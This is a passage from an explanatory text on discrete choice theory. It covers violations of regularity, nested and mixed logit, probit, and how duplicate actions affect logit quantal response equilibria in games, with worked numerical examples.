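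The *compromise effect* is harder to explain convincingly. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that people offered two of three cameras were roughly indifferent between them, but people offered all three preferred the middle one to the cheaper, worse camera and the more expensive, better one. Suppose every pair splits 50–50, and with all three available the middle camera gets 46% and the others 27% each. No camera's share rises when the third is added, and a random utility model can fit these figures. But for the middle camera to get only 50% against each of the others, 46% of people would have to rank it last. It seems more likely that the extremes make the middle camera look better.

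If the joint distribution of total utilities stays the same across menus, changing the shape of the errors or their correlations can't explain a violation of regularity. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that letting tastes vary across people, as mixed logit does, doesn't help either. To explain a violation, the utilities or the distribution of the errors must change with the menu. For example, a diner may refuse to order the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive dish makes the first one acceptable, so the probability of choosing it rises from zero.

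| Observed pattern | Violates regularity? | What could repair the model |
|---|---|---|
| A new option takes mostly from those it resembles | No | Correlated errors or varied tastes |
| Some comparisons are noisier than others | No | Errors with unequal spreads |
| A new option takes mostly from those it resembles least, without raising any share | No | A random utility model, but perhaps with implausible rankings |
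| A new option raises an existing option's share | Yes | Utilities or errors that depend on the menu |

Psychologists have proposed several models of the last kind. In *decision field theory*, preferences build up over time as attention moves between attributes, and similar options compete more strongly than dissimilar ones. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that this competition can produce the attraction effect, and that the theory predicts a larger effect when people deliberate longer. Several experiments have confirmed this prediction, so the attraction effect is hard to explain as carelessness.

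## Choice models that give up IIA

To allow for similar options, economists usually keep the random utility model and change one of four assumptions behind logit. These are that the errors are independent, that they have the same variance, that they follow a Gumbel distribution, and that everyone with the same observed characteristics gives the same weight to cost, time and so on. Bhat sorts the alternatives to logit in much the same way in *Random Utility-Based Discrete Choice Models for Travel Demand Analysis*.

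| Model | Assumption it drops | Where the pattern of similarity comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nested logit and its relatives | Independent errors | Groups that the analyst names in advance |
| Heteroscedastic logit | A common spread | One spread per option, with nothing about particular pairs |
| Probit | Gumbel shape, and usually independence | Correlations, estimated directly or derived from measured attributes |
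| Mixed logit | Common tastes | Measured attributes and an assumed distribution of tastes |

In their standard forms, all four remain random utility models whose errors and tastes do not depend on the menu. They can therefore produce the similarity effect but not the attraction effect, which violates regularity. The precision λ is 1 throughout this section.

### Nested logit

Nested logit sorts the options into groups, often called nests, and lets errors be correlated within a group. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, wanted it for housing, because homes in the same community share features that the analyst has not recorded. The probability that every error εⱼ is below its own limit zⱼ is

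exp(−Σₘ [Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ/τₘ)]^τₘ)

The outer sum runs over the groups m, and the inner sum runs over the options j in group m. Removing every limit except one leaves exp(−exp(−zⱼ)), so each error on its own still has a standard Gumbel distribution. If every τ is 1, the formula becomes a product of separate Gumbel probabilities, and the model is ordinary logit. As a group's τ falls towards 0, the lowest limit in the group dominates the inner sum, so the errors in the group all become equal.

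Bierlaire's *Nested logit* shows that the correlation between two errors in a group is 1 − τ², so τ = 0.5 means a correlation of 0.75. McFadden's paper gives 1 − τ, but this can't be right, because the difference between two errors in a group is logistic with τ times the usual spread, which implies 1 − τ².

Bierlaire derives the choice probabilities by splitting each error into a part that the whole group shares and a part specific to the option. When a commuter compares two buses, the shared part cancels. The remaining parts are independent Gumbel errors with τ times the usual spread, so choice within the group follows logit with a precision of 1/τ:

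P(i | group m) = exp(Vᵢ/τₘ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τₘ)

The best option in the group then competes with the best options of the other groups. Its systematic utility is the group's log-sum at precision 1/τ,

Lₘ = τₘ·ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τₘ)

and the shared part has whatever distribution brings the total error back to a standard Gumbel. The choice between groups is therefore another logit, P(group m) = exp(Lₘ) / Σₙ exp(Lₙ), and multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of option i. These are stages in the calculation. The commuter doesn't have to decide on "a bus" before deciding which one.

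Some software uses a version that does not divide the utilities by τ. According to *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, this version is not compatible with random utility maximisation.

### The buses again

Logit gave two identical buses two thirds of the commuters when the car was equally good. Put the buses in one group, leave the car by itself, and set all three systematic utilities to 0. The car's weight is 1 and the bus group's is 2^τ, so the two buses together get

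2^τ / (1 + 2^τ)

With two bus colours, the buses' combined share is 66.7% at τ = 1 and 58.6% at τ = 0.5, and it approaches Debreu's answer of 50% only as τ falls to 0. At any higher value of τ, adding enough colours would still bring the car's share close to zero. With ten colours and τ = 0.5, for example, the buses get 76%.

Nested logit also removes the jump that came from counting near-duplicates as either one option or two. If τ = 0.1 and the buses are identical, the car's share is 48.3%. Raising the red bus's utility by 0.01 lowers that share to 48.1%. In the limit as τ approaches 0, however, a bus that is even slightly better than the other takes all the bus passengers.

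The table uses the express bus example again. The existing alternatives are a car with a systematic utility of 2, an ordinary bus with 1 and a train with 0. The added express bus has the same utility as the ordinary bus and is in the same group.

| | Before | After, τ = 1 | After, τ = 0.5 | After, τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 66.5% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 66.5% |
| Ordinary bus | 24.5% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
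| Express bus | – | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| Train | 9.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

At τ = 0.5, 39% of the express passengers are former drivers, compared with two thirds under logit. A planner concerned with road traffic needs to know τ at least as much as the quality of the new bus.

The car and the train still lose the same proportion of their share, 9.2% at τ = 0.5. IIA fails in nested logit only in a limited way. Write Sₘ for the sum of exp(Vⱼ/τₘ) over the available options in group m. The probability of option i is proportional to

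exp(Vᵢ/τₘ)·Sₘ^(τₘ − 1)

For two options in the same group, the S terms cancel and the odds are exp((Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/τₘ) on every menu, so IIA holds. The odds between options in different groups depend only on the options in those two groups. Adding the red bus changes the car's odds against the blue bus from 1 to 2^(1 − τ), or 1.41 at τ = 0.5. Adding a ferry in a group of its own would not change those odds.

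### Estimating τ, and choosing the groups

Bierlaire fits a nested logit model to 2,544 choices among three flights: a nonstop, a one-stop on a single airline, and a one-stop that changes airlines. Grouping the one-stop flights gives a τ of 0.55, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between their errors. The log-likelihood rises from −1,635.1 under logit to −1,613.9, a large gain for one extra parameter and strong evidence for the grouping.

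Bhat points out that the analyst has to specify the groups beforehand, that the number of possible groupings grows rapidly with the number of options, and that real competition may be a matter of degree that no division into separate groups can represent. Even once the groups are chosen, the results can depend on whether they all share the same τ. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* analyses Japanese firms' choices among 57 European regions, grouped by country. With the same τ for every country, the estimate of τ is 0.85 and the weight on the corporate tax rate is −4.1. With a separate τ for each country that has more than one region, the estimates run from 0.18 for the Netherlands to 0.86 for the United Kingdom, and the weight on tax shrinks to −2.4. The two versions have quite different implications for a government wondering whether a tax cut would attract factories.

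Nested logit belongs to a larger family that McFadden called *generalised extreme value* models. The analyst picks a function G of the weights yⱼ = exp(Vⱼ), and the errors have the joint distribution exp(−G(exp(−z₁), …, exp(−zₙ))). G must be non-negative, must double when all its arguments double, and must grow without limit as any argument does. Its mixed derivatives must also alternate in sign, so that no combination of errors gets a negative probability. The doubling property does most of the work. The highest total utility is below t with probability

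exp(−G(y₁, …, yₙ)·exp(−t))

which is a Gumbel distribution with location ln G. So ln G replaces the log-sum, and the probability of choosing option i is the rate at which ln G rises with Vᵢ. If G is a plain sum, this is logit. If G is the sum over groups of [Σⱼ yⱼ^(1/τₘ)]^τₘ, it is nested logit.

Bhat lists several other members. One correlates options that are next to each other in a natural order, such as departure times, and another gives each pair of options its own parameter. *Cross-nested logit* lets an option belong partly to several groups, so an express bus could be grouped partly with other buses and partly with other fast ways to travel. All keep simple formulas for the probabilities, but the more flexible ones have so many parameters that the analyst usually has to restrict them, which again means deciding in advance which options resemble each other.

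Giving up IIA also makes estimation harder when there are many alternatives. McFadden shows that if logit is correct, an analyst studying a city with a hundred thousand homes can estimate the weights from each household's chosen home and a random handful of the others. This works because, under IIA, the omitted homes don't affect the odds among those that remain. Without IIA, the shortcut isn't generally valid.

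### Letting the data find the groups

Kovach and Tserenjigmid reverse the usual procedure and define similarity by the choices themselves. Two options are *revealed similar* if the odds between them are the same on every menu that contains both. IIA then splits into two requirements about adding an option x to a menu that contains a and b:

- If x is similar to both a and b, or to neither, the odds between a and b do not change.
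- If x is similar to only one of them, the odds do not change either.

The similarity effect contradicts only the requirement about an x that is similar to one option and not the other. Kovach and Tserenjigmid drop it and keep the rest. Provided that at least three options are mutually dissimilar and every option has a positive probability, they prove that the remaining requirement holds exactly when the options fall into fixed groups and choice has two stages:

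P(a | M) = [v(Mₘ) / Σₙ v(Mₙ)] × [u(a) / Σ u(b)]

Here Mₘ is the part of the menu that lies in a's group, and the last sum runs over the options b in Mₘ. Each option has a fixed weight u, but the group's value v can depend in any way on which of its members are available. Nested logit is the special case where v is the group's total weight raised to the power τ, and it requires a further axiom.

Textbooks often describe nested logit as IIA within groups plus independence from outside groups. The broader model also fits that description, but it allows some behaviour that nested logit excludes. For example, if a brand's value depends on its most eye-catching product, adding an expensive product that few people buy could attract customers to the brand's ordinary one. The ordinary product's share could even rise, which would violate regularity.

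In nested logit itself, adding an option can raise another option's share if τ is above 1. Suppose a car has a systematic utility of 3, a blue bus has 0, and τ is 2 for the nest of buses. Adding an identical red bus raises the blue bus's share from 4.7% to 8.3%. Kovach and Tserenjigmid cite published estimates of τ above 1, including one from a study of product bundles, where such an increase is less absurd because products can be complements. But a τ above 1 is not a promising explanation of decoy effects. Suppose a target and a competitor start with equal shares, and a decoy in the target's nest is chosen by 2% of people and raises the target's share by 9 percentage points. τ would have to be about 13.

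Options that are similar under this definition can also be dissimilar in the ordinary sense. In the earlier camera example, the cheapest and the most expensive camera are revealed similar because the odds between them are even on every menu. Nested logit fits all the shares perfectly by grouping these two, with τ at about 0.23, even though they are the furthest apart in price. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the groups reflect shared features.

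To recover groups from data, Kovach and Tserenjigmid measure how much the logarithm of the odds between each pair of options varies across menus. They treat a pair as similar if this variation is below some threshold, and keep the thresholds that sort the options into consistent groups. This leaves at most as many candidate groupings as there are options. They then score each candidate's violations by adding the changes in odds within groups to the changes in odds between groups whose contents stayed the same. Scoring only the changes within groups would favour splitting the options too finely, since a group with one option has no odds within it to change.

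In simulated choices among six options in two groups of three, the method found the right groups in all 1,600 trials with little or no noise, and in 395 and 391 out of 400 trials at the two highest noise levels. But the simulated choosers followed a two-stage rule, so we can't tell from these trials how the method performs when real choices fit no grouping. The method also needs choices from many overlapping menus, which surveys of commuters seldom provide.

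Cross-nested logit is even less restrictive. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that it can reproduce any positive choice probabilities, including those that show the attraction effect, if the analyst can freely choose the overlapping groups, the memberships and the parameters. Any predictions therefore come from restrictions that the analyst imposes.

### Errors with unequal spreads

Bhat's heteroscedastic logit keeps independent Gumbel errors but gives each option its own spread. For example, if some trains are packed and others nearly empty, comfort varies much more among train journeys than among car journeys, so an analyst who hasn't measured comfort should expect a wider spread of errors for the train. The choice probabilities no longer have a closed form, but a computer can calculate each one from a single integral, however many options there are.

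Bhat applied the model to business travellers between Toronto and Montreal, who chose among car, train and plane. He also tried all three ways of grouping two of the options. Two groupings gave a τ above 1, and the other fitted no better than logit. Allowing unequal error spreads fitted better than logit, with the widest spread for the train and the narrowest for the plane. Under this model, an improvement in rail service attracts a larger proportion of air passengers than of drivers, because unobserved circumstances vary less for air and more air passengers are close to switching. Under logit, the two proportions would be equal and the forecast of new rail passengers would be higher. The implied value of an hour saved on board rises from $14.70 under logit to $20.80 with unequal spreads.

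The statistical evidence for unequal spreads is weaker than Bhat's own tests suggest. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* refits the model to the same survey data and, using a likelihood-ratio test, rejects equal spreads at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

This model doesn't require researchers to group the options. But a single spread for each option can't represent that the bus is more like the tram than like the car. The model therefore suits Busemeyer's gambles better than choices among similar options.

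### Normal errors

A model with normal errors is called *probit*. If the errors are independent, probit gives the same answer as logit in Debreu's example, so changing the shape of the distribution alone achieves little here. The normal distribution is useful because it allows any pattern of correlation between the errors.

With equal variances and a correlation of ρ between the two buses' errors, the car's probability in the bus example is

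1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

with the angle in radians. This gives 1/3 at ρ = 0 and 1/2 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.75 it gives 42.0%, while nested logit with the same correlation gives 41.4%. In this example, the correlation matters far more than whether the errors are Gumbel or normal.

Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, let tastes for each option's attributes vary between commuters. Someone who minds delays more than the analyst expects will dislike every slow option more than predicted, so options with similar attributes have correlated errors. They found that probit and logit gave substantially different predictions for commuters to central Washington, D.C.

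Their example had three options, and they thought four or five quite feasible. Computation limited the number, because a probit probability with n options requires an integral over n − 1 differences between errors. Analysts now usually approximate this integral by simulation.

Deriving correlations from attributes also helps with forecasting. An analyst who estimates a separate correlation for each of the 45 pairs among ten options still has none for an eleventh. If the correlations come from price and travel time, the analyst can calculate them for a bus that doesn't exist yet. The method fails when buses share something unmeasured, such as crowding. The analyst then has to add a shared error for buses, which takes the same judgement about which options to group as nested logit does.

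### Mixed logit

Mixed logit lets tastes vary but keeps the logit rule for each person. Let xᵢ be the list of option i's measured attributes and β a person's weights on them. The choice probability is the average, over the distribution of β in the population, of

exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

where β·xᵢ adds up the attributes multiplied by their weights. IIA holds for each value of β but generally not for the average, as happened with the comfort buyers and price buyers in the car market. Analysts usually assume a normal distribution for some of the weights, draw many values of β from it and average the resulting logit probabilities.

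Bhat explains that the same formula can represent correlated errors. If each commuter has a random liking for buses in general, it raises or lowers the utilities of the red bus and the blue bus together. A taste for buses that varies across people is mathematically equivalent to an error that the two buses share.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of almost any random utility model as closely as one likes. They assume that utility varies continuously with attributes and personal characteristics, that ties have zero probability, and that all the options differ in their observed attributes. In the proof, they approximate each person's utility by a polynomial in the attributes and add independent Gumbel errors so small that they hardly affect any choice. Given the polynomial's coefficients,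 the choice probabilities are logit, and averaging them over the coefficients gives mixed logit. They use Gumbel errors for convenience, since small normal errors would also work but would require more computation.

So anyone who accepts random utility can use logit as a building block without believing that IIA holds for the population. But the theorem only guarantees that a good approximation exists. As McFadden and Train say, it gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to use or how many polynomial terms to include. It also doesn't guarantee that the data can determine the parameters.

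Users of the theorem may underestimate how much the polynomial terms matter. Suppose a café sells small, medium and large coffees, and each customer's utility is a personal weight times the size, plus a bonus for the medium that is the same for everyone. If the sizes are evenly spaced, the medium's utility is the average of the other two plus the bonus. Ignoring the errors, nobody ranks the medium last if the bonus is positive, and nobody ranks it first if the bonus is negative. The model therefore can't closely match a population in which some customers rank the medium first and others rank it last, whatever the distribution of weights. Adding the square of the size, with its own weight that varies across customers, solves the problem.

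*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) turns this into a general condition. For a fixed set of options, mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across menus only if no option's attribute list is a weighted sum of the others' lists, with weights that sum to 1. The coffee example violates this condition because the medium's size is half the small's plus half the large's. Meeting the condition with n options requires at least n − 1 attributes, counting squares and products of attributes, and many applied studies use fewer.

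The paper's example uses data on DVD sales, with four options and two attributes. In this setting, the model can't closely approximate half of the possible rankings of the options, and no distribution of tastes can produce much substitution between products 1 and 3. This could mislead a shop that has to drop product 1 or product 2. If half of its customers want product 3, a quarter want product 1 with product 3 as their second choice, and a quarter want product 2 or nothing, dropping product 1 would lose no sales, because its buyers would switch to product 3. The fitted model can't predict that switch, so it may lead the shop to drop product 2 and lose a quarter of its customers.

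## Noisy play in equilibrium, and what an added action does

In a game, adding an action can change the systematic utility of the actions already available. An action's expected payoff depends on what the other players do, and they adjust to the actions they expect to meet. When a penalty taker learns to shoot to the right, the goalkeeper dives differently, which can change the expected payoff of shooting to the left. This doesn't happen in the commuter's choice, where adding a second bus leaves the utility of the car unchanged.

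### Quantal response equilibrium

A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, players have correct beliefs about each other's mixed strategies and use only actions with the highest expected payoff against them. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) keeps the assumption of correct beliefs but lets players make errors when choosing actions.

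Their model starts from a *quantal response function*, which turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into probabilities of playing them. A QRE is a set of mixed strategies, one for each player, in which each player's probabilities are the quantal response to the expected payoffs that the others' probabilities produce. In *logit QRE*, the function is the logit rule, with the expected payoff u(a) of each action a as its systematic utility. In single-person choice, an analyst can calculate the probabilities directly from the utilities. In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on that player's own, so the analyst has to solve for all the probabilities together.

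In a crowding problem adapted from Goeree and colleagues, two people each choose between a beach and a park. The park is worth 0.5, and the beach is worth 1.25 minus the probability that the other person goes there. Someone who expects the other to go to the beach half the time values it at 0.75, and at λ = 2 goes there with probability 62.2%. But if both reason like this, their belief of 50% is wrong. Someone who expects 62.2% values the beach at only 0.63 and goes with probability 56.3%, so that belief is wrong too. Belief and behaviour agree at 58.3%, which is the logit QRE. In the Nash equilibrium where both people behave alike, each goes to the beach 75% of the time, since that makes the two places equally good. The logit QRE moves towards this as the precision λ rises, reaching 67.6% at λ = 10.

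Every finite game has at least one logit QRE. The logit responses change continuously with the probabilities they respond to, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous map from the set of all mixed strategies into itself maps some point to itself. A game can have more than one logit QRE. Suppose two friends choose between two cafés, and each gets 1 if they pick the same one and 0 otherwise. Up to λ = 2, the only logit QRE has both friends choosing each café with probability 1/2. At λ = 3 there are two more, one for each café, in which each friend picks that café 93% of the time.

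As λ grows without limit, logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium. If action b earns less than action a by a gap that doesn't shrink to zero, the odds of b against a are exp(−λ × gap), which tends to zero, so in the limit players choose only best responses. But some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. Suppose two people each get 1 if both sign a contract and 0 otherwise. Neither signing is a Nash equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing. With any noise, though, the other person sometimes signs, so signing has the higher expected payoff. Each person therefore signs more than half the time at every positive λ, and no sequence of logit equilibria converges to the outcome where nobody signs.

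McKelvey and Palfrey also show that logit QRE selects a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning those without special coincidences in the payoffs, such as two equally good cafés. At λ = 0 everyone plays uniformly at random. As λ rises, one continuous path of equilibria leads from there to a particular Nash equilibrium, which the theory can treat as its prediction.

### IIA at fixed beliefs and in equilibrium

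If the other players' probabilities are held constant, each action's expected payoff is fixed. The odds of action a against action b are then exp(λ(u(a) − u(b))), regardless of which other actions are available. This is IIA at fixed beliefs, and every player in a logit QRE satisfies it. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, accordingly describe logit QRE as relying on Luce's axiom, so that adding an action doesn't change the odds between two others. This holds only if the two actions' expected payoffs stay the same, and in equilibrium they generally change when an action is added.

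Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) make the point with two small games in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*. The first game has only the actions a and b, and the second adds c. Each cell in the table gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's. The original example leaves the payoffs for c general, so the numbers used here are one of many possible choices.

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
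|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| c (second game only) | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |

Without c, player 2 always gets nothing, so they play Left and Right equally often. Actions a and b are then both worth 1, and player 1 chooses each half the time. Adding c makes Right more attractive, because player 2 earns 3 from playing Right against c. This makes a better for player 1, although the payoffs from a and b haven't changed. At λ = 2, player 2 plays Right 77.1% of the time, a is worth 1.54, and player 1 chooses a with probability 59.6% and b and c with probability 20.2% each. The odds of a against b rise from 1 to 2.95. Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that the odds change for every positive λ unless player 2 gets the same payoff from Left and Right against c.

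Regularity fails here as well, since adding c raised the probability of a from 50% to 59.6%. That increase would contradict every random utility model with fixed utilities in single-person choice, but not in this game, where player 1 follows the logit rule exactly and the change in player 2's probabilities has made a better. If those probabilities had not changed, all three actions would have been worth 1 and player 1 would have chosen each a third of the time.

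Comparing how people play two games with different menus therefore does not test IIA. To test it, a researcher could have a computer opponent play Left and Right at announced rates and keep those rates fixed when adding c. Otherwise, the researcher can calculate expected payoffs from how the opponents actually played in each game and check whether the odds match those payoffs at a single λ.

### A duplicate in matching pennies

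In matching pennies, two players each choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, player 2 gets 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0. By symmetry, both play Heads half the time in the logit QRE at every λ. Now suppose player 1 has a duplicate action, a second button that plays Heads.

Let p be the probability that player 1 presses either Heads button, and q the probability that player 2 plays Heads. Each Heads button wins with probability q and Tails wins with probability 1 − q. At λ = 2, the two Heads buttons have a combined weight of 2·exp(2q), against exp(2(1 − q)) for Tails. Player 2 wins with probability 1 − p by playing Heads and p by playing Tails. The two logit rules become

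p / (1 − p) = 2·exp(2(2q − 1))

q / (1 − q) = exp(2(1 − 2p))

If player 2 went on playing Heads half the time, the exponential in the first equation would be 1 and the two buttons together would have probability 2/3, as in the red bus problem. But when player 1 plays Heads two thirds of the time, player 2 does better with Tails, and the more player 2 plays Tails, the less Heads is worth to player 1. In the first equation p rises with q, and in the second q falls as p rises, so there is exactly one solution, p = 0.5866 and q = 0.4142. As a check, both sides of the first equation come to 1.419 (0.5866/0.4134 and 2·exp(−0.343)), and both sides of the second come to 0.707 (0.4142/0.5858 and exp(−0.346)).

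Player 1 now presses one of the Heads buttons 58.7% of the time, and player 2 plays Heads 41.4% of the time instead of 50%. The odds of the original Heads button against Tails fall from 1 to 0.71. Player 2's reaction undoes about half of the duplicate's effect on player 1, but it also means that the duplicate changes the play of someone whose own menu stayed the same. The extra button also lowers player 1's chance of winning from 50% to 48.5%.

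The table shows how this depends on precision.

| λ | Player 1 plays Heads (both buttons) | Player 2 plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 63.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 44.0% |
| 20 | 50.2% | 48.3% |

As λ rises, player 1's excess of Heads shrinks steadily, while player 2's shift towards Tails first grows and then shrinks. At λ = 0, player 2 ignores payoffs and doesn't react. At λ = 20, player 2 would react strongly to any excess of Heads, so only a tiny excess can remain in equilibrium. In the Nash equilibria, the duplicate's only effect is that player 1 can divide the 50% on Heads between the two buttons in any way.

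Nested responses reduce the distortion. If the two Heads buttons form a group, the 2 in the first equation becomes 2^τ and the second equation stays the same. At τ = 0.5, player 1 chooses one of the two buttons 54.3% of the time and player 2 plays Heads 45.7% of the time. As τ approaches 0, both figures return to 50%.

| λ = 2 | Heads buttons at unchanged beliefs | Heads buttons in equilibrium | Player 2's Heads in equilibrium |
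|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 66.7% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Nested, τ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 54.3% | 45.7% |

A logit player in equilibrium and a nested player facing an unchanged opponent both play Heads a little under 59% of the time, so an experimenter would need player 2's choices as well as player 1's to tell them apart.

If errors are mistakes, 2/3 is a reasonable answer as long as beliefs stay the same, as it was for the commuter who tapped a travel app without looking. In equilibrium, though, Player 2 also has to expect the excess of Heads, either because they know about the extra button or because they have seen enough rounds. In a single round against someone who thinks the game is ordinary matching pennies, the prediction would go back to 2/3 and 50%.

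### When a duplicate changes which equilibrium people reach

The shift in matching pennies is moderate and disappears at high precision. In a game with several Nash equilibria, a duplicate action can have a more drastic effect, because it can redirect the path that starts at λ = 0. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2010) uses a coordination game from experiments by Goeree and Holt, with payoffs in cents.

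| Row player | Column plays Low | Column plays High | Column plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 160, 40 |
| High | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose Low, and another for both to choose High. The column player doesn't use Safe in any Nash equilibrium, because playing Low two thirds of the time and High one third earns 60 on average whatever the row player does, which is more than Safe pays. Noisy column players do sometimes choose Safe, and a row player who chose Low then earns 160. The logit path leads to the equilibrium in which both play High if Safe is listed once, but to the one in which both play Low if the same option is listed twice.

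The reason lies at the start of the path, where the column player chooses at random. With three options, Low earns the row player 83 cents on average and High earns 60. With four options, two of them Safe, the averages are 102.5 and 45. With three options, the row player's initial leaning towards Low is small, and it reverses as the column player moves towards High for the 180-cent payoff. With four, the leaning is strong enough that the column player moves towards Low too.

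Deleting identical columns before calculating anything avoids this only if the columns are exactly identical. Hilbe points out that after a marginal change to one column's payoffs, there is no rule for deleting either. Debreu's critics faced the same problem with near-duplicates.

Hilbe then proves that the problem is not specific to logit. Suppose a formula predicts the row player's behaviour from the payoffs alone and never rates a strictly dominated action best (an action is strictly dominated if another action pays more whatever the opponent does). If adding a copy of one of the column player's options never changes the prediction, the formula cannot be differentiable in the payoffs.

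The proof uses a table in which one column appears three times. Raising one of the row player's payoffs slightly in the third copy leaves two distinct columns, the original and the raised one. Raising the same payoff in the second copy as well leaves the same two distinct columns, so the second rise cannot change the prediction. The copies are interchangeable, so to a first approximation a rise in any one of them has no effect, and neither does a rise in all three together. But raising all three is equivalent to raising the payoff in the original table, where the column appears once. The prediction therefore cannot depend on the row player's payoffs, which contradicts the requirement about dominated actions.

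The result covers logit QRE, probit QRE and any other smooth rule that depends only on payoffs. It does not apply to Nash equilibrium, because best responses are discontinuous. Nested responses also fall outside the theorem, because they depend on how the analyst groups the actions as well as on payoffs. Even so, they completely eliminate the effect of a duplicate action only when τ is near 0.

Hilbe considers the sensitivity acceptable in laboratory work, and perhaps even an advantage. Subjects see the list of actions the experimenter gives them, and two Safe options might well draw attention to the Low equilibrium. In the field, the analyst writes the list. Suppose a firm can stay out of a market by doing nothing or by investing elsewhere. An analyst who lists these as one outside option may predict a different equilibrium from an analyst who lists them as two, and nothing in the firm's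 situation determines which analyst is right. Hilbe concludes that differentiable solution concepts suit well-specified games but not theoretical modelling.

### The case for logit: unrelated games

Sandomirskiy and colleagues offer a reason to accept the logit form anyway. They start with people who play several unrelated games at once, such as poker and rock-paper-scissors on the same evening. An analyst studying the poker would like to ignore the rock-paper-scissors.

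Their framework uses *solution concepts*, rules that assign to every game a set of mixed strategies as possible predictions. Two games can be combined into a *composite game*, in which each player picks one action from each and receives the sum of the two payoffs. They impose three conditions:

- *Bracketing*: if p is a prediction for one game and q for another, then playing p in the first and, independently, q in the second is among the predictions for the composite game.
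- *Expectation-monotonicity*: a player never uses an action less often than another action with a strictly lower expected payoff.
- *Anonymity*: swapping the players' names swaps the predictions and changes nothing else.

The theorem is that any solution concept meeting all three predicts only Nash equilibria, or only logit QRE for one fixed λ. The concept may select among these equilibria, as some refinements of Nash equilibrium do.

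Logit satisfies bracketing because exponentials turn sums into products. An action with payoff u in one game and v in the other has weight exp(λ(u + v)) = exp(λu)·exp(λv), so the probabilities in the composite game are the products of those in the separate games.

The proof that no other noisy solution concept meets the requirements uses simple test games in which only player 1 has a choice, between taking an amount x and taking nothing. Suppose first that player 1 never refuses when x = 1. Then the solution concept allows only Nash equilibria. To see why, suppose that in some game a player used action a although b had a payoff higher by d. We can combine n copies of that game with the test game, where n is larger than 1/d. Playing b in every copy and refusing the 1 gives a higher total payoff than playing a in every copy and taking the 1. By bracketing, the better combination has probability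 zero, since player 1 never refuses, and the worse one has positive probability. This violates expectation-monotonicity.

Now suppose player 1 sometimes refuses the 1. Repeating games in the same way shows that every action in every game has positive probability, and that actions with equal expected payoffs have equal probabilities. To see why the second claim holds, suppose a and b have the same expected payoff but the player uses b more often. In n copies of the game, the odds of playing b every time rather than a every time grow exponentially with n. Eventually "b every time, and refuse the 1" is more likely than "a every time, and take the 1", although its expected payoff is 1 lower.

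Next, combine three test games with the amounts x, y and x + y. Player 1 can earn x + y by taking the first two amounts and refusing the third, or by refusing the first two and taking the third. The totals are equal, so the probabilities must be too. Write r(x) for the odds of taking x against refusing it. Setting the two probabilities equal and dividing through by the probabilities of refusing gives

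r(x) × r(y) = r(x + y)

Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's equation, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Expectation-monotonicity means f never decreases, and the only such solutions are f(x) = λx with λ at least 0. So r(x) = exp(λx). Yellott met the same equation in choices from pairs, where it came from Luce's rule rather than from adding payoffs across unrelated games.

The last step extends the result to any game. If action b is worth x to a player and action c is worth y, we can combine the game with a test game for the amount x − y. Playing b and refusing gives x in total, and so does playing c and taking x − y. These two combinations are therefore equally likely, which implies that the odds of b against c are exp(λ(x − y)), the logit rule. Anonymity is needed only to give all players the same λ. Without it, λ could differ between players, and some could play exact best responses while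 others followed logit.

### Why probit fails

The normal errors compared with logit earlier give odds of 2.44 at a payoff gap of 1 and 6.40 at a gap of 2. If a player treats three test games with amounts 1, 1 and 2 separately, the odds of "take both 1s, refuse the 2" against "refuse both 1s, take the 2" are 2.44² divided by 6.40, or about 0.93. But both combinations pay 2, so a probit player who faces the composite game as one menu of eight actions, each with an independent normal error, must choose them equally often. Separate play is therefore not a probit QRE of the composite game. Sandomirskiy and colleagues' theorem rules out every other non-logit *regular* QRE in the same way. A QRE is regular if its response function is continuous and fully noisy and always favours better actions.

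Suppose a player in any game must also make a decision that doesn't affect payoffs, such as whether to press the button with the left hand or the right. The combined game contains two copies of every action, and bracketing requires that this doubling leave the total probability of each original action unchanged. This is Yellott's condition from the cups of coffee example, and normal errors don't meet it. The extra Heads button in matching pennies duplicates only one action. Adding an unrelated decision can't produce that menu, so bracketing doesn't apply to it, and logit can satisfy bracketing while still mishandling a duplicate.

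### Is bracketing compelling?

Bracketing is hard to object to as a requirement on models. Without it, a prediction for one laboratory game would depend on how many other things the subject was deciding that day, and on whether the analyst had included them in the menu. Sandomirskiy and colleagues stress that they don't require players to treat games separately, only that the model allow it. But a quantal response function makes exactly one prediction in a one-player test game, so allowing separate play amounts to requiring it.

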